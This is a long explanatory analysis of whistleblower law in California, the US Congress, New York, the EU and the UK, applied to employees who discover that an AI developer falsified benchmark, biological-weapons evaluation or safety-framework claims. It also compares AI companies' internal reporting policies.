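A hypothetical large frontier developer in California publishes three false statements. It reports a score of 70% on a coding benchmark when its logs show 60%. It says that a model gave no useful help in a biological-weapons evaluation, when the logs show that the model gave expert-level guidance that is not publicly available. It also says that it followed its safety framework, although it skipped an outside test that the framework required before release.

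Two people discover all three. One is an evaluator who tests models for weapons risks, and the other is a product engineer who works on the coding assistant.

| False result | Does it violate SB 53? | Evaluator's protection | Product engineer's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | Almost certainly not | Labor Code 1102.5, if the score may break another law | The same |
| Biological-weapons evaluation | Yes, unless the good-faith exception applies | SB 53, for reporting the false statement or the danger; also 1102.5 for the false statement | 1102.5, for reporting the false statement |
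| Claim to have followed the framework | Yes, because the company also broke its framework | SB 53 and 1102.5 | 1102.5 |

SB 53 adds no protection for reporting a falsified coding score, because the score normally has no connection with catastrophic risk or the framework. The evaluator's job title doesn't change this. Both employees would have to argue that the company had broken some other law, such as the ban on false advertising.

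If the framework used a coding test to judge whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, the company would benefit from publishing a score that was too low. That false score could violate SB 53.

In the biological-weapons case, the evaluator can report either the false statement or the danger. The false statement is easier to establish because the logs contradict what the company published, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how many people might die. A report about the danger alone might fail if, for example, safeguards in the released product reliably blocked the answers the model gave in testing.

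The product engineer can report the false statement too, because SB 53 explicitly preserves other employees' right under Labor Code 1102.5 to report violations of the act. The two employees' positions would differ more if the company published the alarming result accurately and released the model anyway, without violating its framework or any law. The evaluator could still report a catastrophic danger, but the product engineer would have no violation to report.

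A false claim about the framework is the simplest of the three to report, because the employee does not have to show any danger. The company promised an outside test in its framework and skipped it. If the company had less than $500 million in revenue, the specific ban on false claims about frameworks would not apply, but the employee could still argue that the claim was a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

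Both laws protect only employees. A self-employed tester who ran a biological-weapons evaluation would normally have no protection under either, despite knowing more about the result than a product engineer on staff. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

### The dispute over eligibility

Earlier drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Critics object that late amendments narrowed eligibility to employees with particular responsibilities. A security engineer or product manager who discovers a grave danger by accident might have to work out whether their job description qualifies them to report it. LawAI also criticises the law for not protecting firms that evaluate models. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the law a step in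 the right direction that does not go far enough.

LawAI acknowledges one reason for the limits, which is that people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. OnLabor notes that legislators also have to consider companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Reports about weapons tests may also contain dangerous information, which is partly why the California Legislature exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law.

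These are reasonable arguments for controlling where weapons details can go, but weak ones for excluding a contractor who ran the test and already has the details. The exclusion of contractors is also the more serious gap for falsified results, because ordinary employees can report a false safety statement under the general law.

The public can't yet tell how often employees have used SB 53, because the attorney general's annual reports, which will include anonymised information about covered employees' disclosures, don't begin until 1 January 2027. A disclosure that describes only a danger may have little effect. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law. A disclosure about a false safety statement avoids this problem because it alleges a violation.

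### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. The bill has no computing threshold and covers nearly anyone who pays people for work, so it would apply to a ten-person start-up as well as to OpenAI. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs.

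They could report an "AI security vulnerability", which is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. They could also report an "AI violation", which the bill defines in two ways:

1. Any violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use of artificial intelligence".
2. Any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

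A reasonable belief would be enough for protection. The report could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. As under SB 53, a report to a journalist would not qualify.

A false coding benchmark score could fit the first definition, because a company that uses one to deceive customers or investors may be violating federal advertising or securities law. The words "related to" make it difficult for the company to argue that marketing falls outside "development, deployment, or use". The bill would therefore help the engineer with the least federal protection today, the one at a private company who tells a manager that a score will mislead investors. It wouldn't help if the score broke no federal law, which might be the case at a laboratory that gives its model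 away.

The falsified biological-weapons result fits the second definition well, because a company that hides evidence of a danger has not responded to it appropriately. The definition fits less well when an evaluator has just discovered a danger, because the company may not have had time to respond. Protecting the warning itself would be clearer. AIWI (2026), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wants Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form.

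A false claim to have followed a safety framework might not fit either definition. Violating California's SB 53 doesn't break federal law, and skipping a promised test doesn't always create a specific danger. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes extending the bill to cover reports that a company ignored its own safety procedures, and argues that this would have covered the concerns employees raised about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. SB 53 already covers such reports at large frontier developers.

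An employee who won under S. 1792 would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill does not provide whistleblower awards like those the SEC pays.

The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, or three from when the employee learned the relevant facts. But the complaint to the Labor Department must follow the procedure in an aviation safety law, which gives employees only 90 days to file. Someone who relied on the six-year limit could miss the deadline for the complaint on which the lawsuit depends.

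The bill would prevent contracts from waiving these rights and arbitration clauses from blocking their use. Sayidali and colleagues note that companies could still ask employees to sign confidentiality terms that restrict whistleblowing, because the bill only makes such terms unenforceable against a whistleblower. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that found sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when a court would not enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. SEC Rule 21F-17 and SB 53 handle this better because they forbid the restrictive agreements themselves.

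Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to state that taking back a whistleblower's equity is retaliation. The current text forbids discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", and a court might apply that to cancelled shares or exclusion from a share sale. An employee in Daniel Kokotajlo's position, with most of the family's wealth in OpenAI equity, could lose that wealth if a court read the text more narrowly. The bill also leaves out unpaid outside researchers, who test models for many companies and can lose their access if they find something embarrassing.

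LawAI separately judged that the bill met almost all of its criteria for a good AI whistleblower law. Legisletter's page *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill after the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

### The 2026 defence-bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. S. 1792 already covered contractors, although they credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

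The defence bill moved slowly. In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one that had not advanced beyond the Senate Armed Services Committee. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It is unconfirmed whether this text includes the whistleblower amendment, but AI employees could not rely on the amendment at that date because the text was still a bill.

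### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. They published it as a 269-page discussion draft to get comments before introducing a bill. The draft borrows from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whose House version Obernolte had sponsored.

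The draft Great American AI Act would protect employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation". The definition quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) includes only violations of federal law or regulations related to developing, deploying or operating AI. The draft drops S. 1792's protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger, but its remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay, are much the same.

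A false coding benchmark would therefore qualify if it broke federal advertising or securities law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the protection more narrowly, as covering violations of "federal AI law", which might exclude ordinary fraud. The definition DLA Piper quotes is a better guide because courts would apply the law's text rather than a summary.

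The draft would handle the false claim about the safety framework better than S. 1792 does, because it would require large developers to follow their published frameworks. Skipping a test the framework requires would then violate federal law, and an employee could report it. An employee reporting a hidden biological-weapons result would still have to identify a violation, perhaps of the draft's requirement to publish risk assessments. DLA Piper notes that these framework and publication rules would expire after three years.

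Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the lack of a danger provision a serious defect and argues that the whistleblower section adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect reports of legal violations. This is true for most employees in California, but the section would add protection for contractors there and for employees in states with weaker laws. Trahan's office has indicated that it might strengthen the section.

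The draft would also suspend for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and it defines development to include evaluating a model before release. The suspended provisions would probably include SB 53's rules on frameworks and risk reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Employees could then lose protection indirectly. California's general whistleblower law applies to every industry and would survive. But if the federal law suspended SB 53's ban on false safety statements, such a statement would no longer violate an enforceable state rule, and an employee who reported one would need to find another violation. SB 53's protection for covered employees who report catastrophic dangers might survive, since it regulates how companies treat staff rather than how they develop models, but companies would probably contest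 this.

The draft would extend some whistleblower protection to more states but offer Californians less than they have now. The Future of Privacy Forum found that California's law and a similar one in Illinois go further than the draft, because they require companies to notify covered employees of their rights and provide an anonymous internal channel. The sponsors present the draft as an improvement, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would raise leading state protections for whistleblowers to "nationwide standards".

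The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Bullock reported in July that its sponsors had not yet introduced it as a bill, and Sayidali and colleagues still called it a draft in August. A discussion draft has no legal force, so it has not displaced SB 53 or any other state law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) also regulates developers of very large models. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Bullock describes its transparency rules as substantially identical to those in SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. It also reports penalties of up to $3 million for each repeated violation.

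The Act does not appear to have its own whistleblower section. The Future of Privacy Forum names only the California and Illinois laws as having protections similar to those in the federal draft. New York employees and individual contractors instead rely on Labor Law 740.

The RAISE Act can still help them by making more kinds of dishonesty illegal. It would add little for the coding benchmark, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, or for the biological-weapons evaluation, because section 740 already protects someone who reports a serious public danger. It could help most when someone reports a false claim that the company followed its safety framework. Without the Act, a New York employee might have to show that the skipped test endangered the public or that the claim deceived customers or investors. Once the Act is in force, showing that the company probably broke its own framework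 should be enough.

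## The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Unlike the United States, which protects whistleblowers subject by subject, the European Union has one law that covers many subjects, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Every member state must provide at least the Directive's minimum protections in national law. Since 2 August 2026, those protections have extended to people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for putting the Directive into national law and still relies on its Employment Rights Act 1996.

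### How the Whistleblower Directive works

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a supplier. It therefore covers freelance testers, whom California's whistleblower laws normally exclude.

The breach must fall within a listed area of EU law, such as product safety, financial services, data protection or consumer protection. The consumer rules ban misleading advertising, so an employee who reports that a company advertised a false score could be protected even without the AI Act. Protection is less certain if the score was advertised only to businesses, because the EU ban protects consumers.

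The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. An employee who had such grounds but turns out to be wrong keeps the protection, and motives don't matter. The employee can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, an attempt to conceal one, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. A company might defeat a rule's purpose by running a required safety test with a scaffold so poor that the model was bound to fail.

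Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what they are doing about it within three months of acknowledging it. Member states must encourage employees to use this channel first where it is likely to work, but employees can go straight to a public authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the Directive protects employees who complain to a manager as well as those who write to a regulator.

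Going public is riskier. The Directive protects an employee who goes public after reporting to an authority if nobody took appropriate action in time. An employee who reports first to the company and then to the authority could wait more than six months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The employee can go public at once if they reasonably believe the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also go public at once if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because officials are colluding with the company. Hiding the result of a weapons evaluation could meet the danger test, but inflating a coding score almost certainly would not.

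The Directive's rule on proof may be its most valuable feature in court. An employee has to show only that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, such as dismissal or a bad appraisal. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. Under this rule, UBS would have had to prove its reasons for dismissing Trevor Murray.

The Directive also overrides confidentiality clauses and trade-secret law if the employee reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The employee may take documents as evidence, unless taking them is itself a crime, such as hacking. Copying a whole folder of model files would be unwise, because most of them would not be necessary to reveal the breach. An exit agreement or arbitration clause cannot remove these rights.

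### When the AI Act came within the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports that someone has infringed the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI models did.

Amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July. They do not change Article 87 or the main duties on general-purpose models, as the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, confirms that the general start date is still 2 August 2026.

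The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. If an engineer reports false accuracy figures for a hiring tool before then, the company may not yet have broken the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 4 is one of these models, so a false score in its documentation would probably not violate the Act yet.

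### Which duties a false result could breach

The Act's strictest testing duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the SB 53 threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the duties of these models' developers. They must evaluate the models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

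A deliberately weak weapons test could therefore violate Article 55 even if the company reported the result accurately. SB 53 has no such rule on test quality, unless the company committed to a better test in its own framework.

Article 53 applies to less powerful general-purpose models too. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must keep technical documentation that includes the model's evaluation results and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.

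Suppose a company publishes a score of 70% on a coding benchmark when its logs record 60%. If the false score appears only in a launch table, the company has probably not broken Article 53. If the company repeats it in either set of documents that Article 53 requires, it probably has, and an employee who reports it could have protection that SB 53 does not offer. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so an engineer at one of these developers may also have no violation to report.

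The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €300 million, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine developers for negligent as well as intentional infringements, including misleading answers to its requests for information.

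Many developers try to show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed it, although Meta refused when it came out. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to run rigorous evaluations that reveal a model's full capabilities, to use independent external evaluators in many cases, and to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

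A signatory that skips a promised outside test has broken its commitment but not necessarily the law, because the Act lets developers comply by other adequate means. An employee would have a stronger case if they could cite Article 55 as well as the Code.

The Code's terms on retaliation are weak. Its signs of a healthy "risk culture" include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These signs may help the AI Office judge a company, but they don't give a dismissed employee a right to sue.

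### The AI Office's reporting tool

In late November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Anyone, including contractors and shareholders, can use it if they have a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can send documents and answer questions anonymously. This is useful in contamination cases, where a first report may contain only part of the evidence and investigators will need to ask for more.

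The Directive treats a report to a competent EU body like a report to a national authority. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected if the company identifies them.

The tool opened about eight months before Article 87 took effect. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged this gap. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, argued that the Directive's product safety rules might already protect some early users. This is plausible for someone who reports a dangerous model but less so for someone who reports an inflated score. It is unclear whether someone who used the tool in December 2025 can rely on Article 87 if their employer dismisses them a year later.

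The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool or what their reports led to. Even a successful report might result in little public information, because the AI Office prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. If these fail, it can demand information or access to the model for its own evaluation. Companies that build products on a model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through another channel, but they must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

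### The British test

To be protected under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a kind of wrongdoing listed in the Act. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage, miscarriages of justice, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. A reform in April 2026 strengthened protection for reports of sexual harassment but did not change protection for reports about AI testing.

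Bad science is not on the list, so the worker has to connect a false result to a law or a danger. Britain has no close equivalent of Article 55. However, the 1996 Act also covers breaches of foreign law, so an evaluator in London can report a violation of the EU's AI Act if the company offers the model in the EU.

The report must also contain enough specific facts to show one of the listed failures, as the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018). "Our logs show 60% and we published 70%" would be specific enough, but "our evaluations are a disgrace" would not.

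The public-interest requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. In *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017), a director of an estate agency believed that his employer had misstated its costs by £2 million to £3 million, reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including him. The Court of Appeal accepted that he could reasonably see this as a matter of public interest. Reporting a benchmark score that misleads thousands of customers should meet the same test if the score also breaks a law.

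These requirements are enough for a report to the employer. For a report to a "prescribed person", a regulator on an official list, the problem must fall within that regulator's field, and the worker must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true.

A worker who goes to a journalist must have the same belief that the information is true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. The worker must normally have already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed regulator, but the Act makes exceptions, for example if the worker reasonably expects retaliation. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious failure, which might include hiding the result of a weapons evaluation.

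As of 2025, the official list included no dedicated AI regulator. The AI Security Institute was not on it, although its staff are probably the officials best able to recognise a falsified evaluation. A report to the Institute would therefore have to meet much the same conditions as a report to a newspaper. The worker could instead go to the competition regulator if the company misled consumers, the financial regulator if it misled investors, or the data-protection regulator if the problem involved personal data.

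The Act cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected report, sets no minimum period of employment and puts no cap on compensation for dismissal. But a dismissed employee wins only if the report was the main reason for the dismissal, a harder test to meet than the American contributing-factor rule.

VinciWorks' *Woodall v Google* (2026) describes how Victoria Woodall, a senior manager at Google UK, reported a client's complaint about a male manager's sexual comments and later lost her role. According to HRKatha, the tribunal accepted that her report was whistleblowing but found too little evidence that it had influenced later decisions, and attributed her redundancy to a wider restructuring. AI companies reorganise often, so an engineer who reports a false evaluation score could easily face the same defence.

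Claims can also be slow. In the Employment Tribunal case *Ms M Urbaityte v Collection Pot Limited*, the claimant, who had worked for the company for under eight weeks, filed her claim in September 2024. The tribunal heard it in May 2026, and she lost.

### Samujjal Purkayastha's claim against Meta

One of the closest British parallels to a falsified benchmark comes from advertising. Samujjal Purkayastha joined Meta in 2020 as a product manager in applied AI research. In March 2022 he moved to the team behind Shops ads, which send people to shops inside Facebook and Instagram. PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* (2025) describes what he says he found there.

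The dispute is about return on ad spend, the revenue an advertisement brings in divided by its cost. Purkayastha alleges that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue for Shops ads but not for ordinary ads. According to his complaint, Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that this had inflated the Shops figure by 17% to 19%. If an advertiser spends £100 and sells goods worth £400, the true return is 4.0, but with 18% inflation Meta would report about 4.7. The complaint alleges that without the extra revenue, Shops ads did no better than ordinary ads and the team had missed its main target instead of beating it.

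He also alleges that Meta subsidised Shops ads' bids for advertising space by up to 100%, so that a £1 bid could compete as if it were £2. A company would give an AI model a similar double advantage if it scored the model more generously than a rival model and also ran it with a better scaffold.

Purkayastha says he raised concerns in several meetings between 2022 and 2024. Meta dismissed him on 19 February 2025. Storyboard18's *Whistleblower claims Meta inflated Shops Ads performance* (2025) reports that Meta says his allegations are without merit and that it is defending the case. Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* quotes Meta as expressing "full confidence in our performance review processes", which suggests it will attribute the dismissal to his performance.

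He asked the tribunal for interim relief, an order that keeps an employee in the job, or at least on the payroll, until the final hearing. To get it, he had to show that he was "likely" to win, which British tribunals take to mean a "pretty good chance", a higher standard than more likely than not. *Ex-Meta Worker Can't Keep Job During Whistleblowing Claim* (Dourou, 2025) reported that he failed on 20 August 2025. The judgment, *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (Employment Tribunal, 2025), dismisses his application in one sentence without giving reasons. PPC Land dates his complaint to the same day, but he must have filed it earlier for the tribunal to hear it then.

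The refusal leaves open whether Meta inflated the figures and why it dismissed him. The official page for the case lists no other Employment Tribunal decision, so the main claim appears unresolved. If the data scientists' review exists and found what he alleges, he should be able to show that his belief was reasonable. Proving the reason for his dismissal will probably be harder, because he says he began raising the problem in 2022 and kept his job until 2025.

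### One falsified evaluation in three cities

Suppose a large frontier developer offers the same model in the EU, Britain and California. Its tests show that the model gives expert help with biological weapons, but the developer publishes a result showing no useful help and repeats it in its documentation for the AI Office. An evaluator on its staff finds the real logs. In California, the evaluator is a covered employee under SB 53.

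| | Paris | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a manager | Protected | Protected | Protected if the manager has authority over the evaluator or can investigate |
| Telling a regulator | Protected; the AI Office accepts anonymous reports | Protected if the matter falls within a prescribed regulator's field | Protected for the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Telling a journalist | Protected if an authority failed to act, or at once if the danger is imminent or manifest | Protected if the report meets the extra conditions | Not protected by SB 53 |
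| Proving retaliation | The employer must justify its action once the evaluator shows a report and some harm | The report must be the main reason for a dismissal | The report must have contributed; the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence |

The evaluator in Paris has the strongest position. France rewrote its whistleblower law in 2022 to implement the Directive, and the law covers breaches of EU law generally. French courts treat a retaliatory dismissal as void, so the evaluator could ask for the job back. The main uncertainty is how courts will apply Article 87, which had been in force for only four months by early December 2026.

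In London, the safest first step is to tell a manager in writing that the company has broken the AI Act and endangered the public. If the company does nothing, that report makes it easier to justify going to a journalist. The evaluator in San Francisco has no such route to the press under SB 53, but has a more favourable test of causation than in London and a clear official to write to.

All three could also use the AI Office's tool, since the Commission's description does not require users to live in the EU. But the Directive would not give the San Francisco evaluator a claim in a California court, and SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign regulators. SB 53 would protect sending the same logs to the state attorney general, though the company could argue that it dismissed the evaluator only for the report to the AI Office.

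## Where a report can be sent, inside and outside the company

Suppose an AI company advertises a score of 70% on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. An engineer finds that the score came from a specially tuned version of the model, and that the version released to customers scored 60%. Whistleblower laws affect whom the engineer can safely tell, but they don't guarantee that the recipient can find the evaluation log, understand it or keep the engineer's name secret.

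### The manager and the evaluation team

A manager can often settle whether results were falsified within a day, by opening the evaluation log and asking who filled in the results table. But the manager will normally know who complained, and may have chosen the flattering version of the results. Even an honest manager may lack the authority to correct a table that senior executives approved.

The evaluation team is better placed to establish the facts because it can check which model file produced each result and rerun the released version. If the model's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error on 500 tasks is about 2.2 percentage points, so a score of 70% would almost never occur by chance. However, the team usually can't make anyone publish a correction, and it may have produced the misleading score itself.

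"Which version did the 70% come from?" is a sensible first question because it gives a colleague who made a mistake the chance to fix it. But the question may be too neutral to count as a report in a later retaliation case. If the answer is evasive, the engineer should put the suspicion in writing, including both scores and why the difference matters.

### The hotline and the board

A hotline lets an employee report a concern without going through their manager. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), anyone who works for the company can contact its Integrity Line anonymously, by voice or in writing. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify the sender, but can ask follow-up questions through the same line.

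The Compliance team runs the line and handles each report according to its type. Misconduct includes fraud and deliberate violations of company rules on safe testing, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of it within two business days. An investigator then collects documents, interviews the people involved, and takes the findings to HR and the appropriate manager to agree on any discipline. The person who made the report should normally hear back within 30 days. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

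When someone raises an "AI Safety Concern" at OpenAI, such as a gap in testing before a launch, compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation.

That process is meant for disagreements about how much testing is enough and is poorly suited to falsification, because the executives who ordered a false safety result may be the right decision-makers and may have known what they were doing. So an employee with evidence of deliberate falsification should report it as misconduct.

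Directors have the most power inside a company. They can demand records, hire outside investigators and remove executives. But they often depend on management to explain technical matters, and staff may filter a report before it reaches them. SB 53 limits this filtering for reports made through large developers' anonymous channels. OpenAI's policy lets Compliance refer serious cases to board committees, but it doesn't describe a way for an employee to appeal to those committees.

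### How five companies' policies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine developers' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features. The Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, used public documents and companies' survey answers, and gave a zero where it found no information. Each policy's overall score is the average of its scores on five groups of features.

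One feature that bears directly on falsified results is whether the policy protects someone who reports that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed the results of safety evaluations.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Who handles reports | Overall score | Score for covering deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance, with other internal investigators | 5.4 | 2 |
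| Anthropic | Only the part about its safety framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | 5.7 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct describes some channels | Not stated in a public policy | 5.6 | 10 |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct summarises it | Under planned rules for AI risks, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | 4.7 | 10 |
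| xAI | No | Not stated in a public policy | 1.0 | 0 |

Anthropic and Meta told the Institute that their policies cover misleading statements about AI capabilities. OpenAI did not select that option. Its policy doesn't mention false evaluation results, but it covers fraud, which may include a false score that deceives customers.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and containing dangerous models. Hiding the result of a weapons evaluation could fall under the published policy, but inflating a coding score would probably come under a broader policy that Anthropic keeps internal. The table's details on who handles Anthropic's reports come from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), and Anthropic has since added more reporting channels.

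Google told the Future of Life Institute that nothing had changed since the institute's earlier survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025). xAI skipped the 2026 survey, so its score relies on its 2025 answers. xAI has said that employees can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but that would not help someone trying to report an inflated coding score.

The small differences between the top three scores mean little. The Institute gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's published policy describes it. Changing the zero to a ten would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. Outsiders can spot this mistake because OpenAI published its policy, but they can't check this way whether Google's and Meta's policies deserve their high marks for including deception among the concerns staff can report.

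A company with a good whistleblowing policy can still treat whistleblowers badly. The Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company undermines them by enforcing the non-disparagement agreement Sarah Wynn-Williams signed.

AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, worked with outside experts to compare the three-page 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with the EU's Whistleblower Directive and best-practice principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It made 13 recommendations. OpenAI's 13-page revision fully or partly addressed eight of them, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the advice, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

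AIWI still found important gaps in the policy. It does not provide for the monthly updates that SB 53 requires or set out a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. It also does not make clear how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable, because American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at any time. An employee should therefore rely on a statute if one applies.

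None of these companies regularly publishes figures on how many reports it receives, how it responds to them, or how many people leave after making one. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a hotline has ever led a company to correct a false score.

Many employees don't trust the hotlines. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. One former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is.

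### Whether to report inside first

OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report internally so that it can understand problems early and fix them. It argues that safety concerns often take a lot of context to judge. This argument is a good one for evaluation errors in particular, because a colleague may know immediately that someone copied the wrong row into a table, while a regulator could take months to find out. Internal reporting also keeps trade secrets and dangerous weapons information inside the company.

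Some evidence suggests that internal reporting helps companies too. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have caused this, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

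The National Whistleblower Center, an American support group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if the legal department handles the reports. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass a complaint on to the government. An internal report can also give the people responsible time to delete messages. The Dodd-Frank Act does not protect someone who has told only the company.

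AIWI also cites two figures on internal reporting and retaliation, but they don't show how much more risk internal reporters face. About 75% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in retaliation cases documented by the SEC. If 75% of all whistleblowers report internally first, these figures would mean that internal reporters suffer retaliation about six times as often as others. But the 75% figure covers only award winners, and if the share among all whistleblowers is 95%, the two groups would face the same risk. Internal reporters probably do face more risk, since a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

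Where to report should depend largely on who is likely to be responsible. AIWI suggests asking whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem and whether the report fits with management's interests. An engineer who suspects a mix-up between two model versions should normally start with a colleague, but one who has seen an executive instruct staff to hide the log should talk to a lawyer first and consider going straight to a regulator.

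Most insiders try the company first. In a separate set of case studies, AIWI found that people usually went outside only after the internal process had failed. A company that wants to keep reports internal therefore has a good reason to act on them.

### Regulators and legislators

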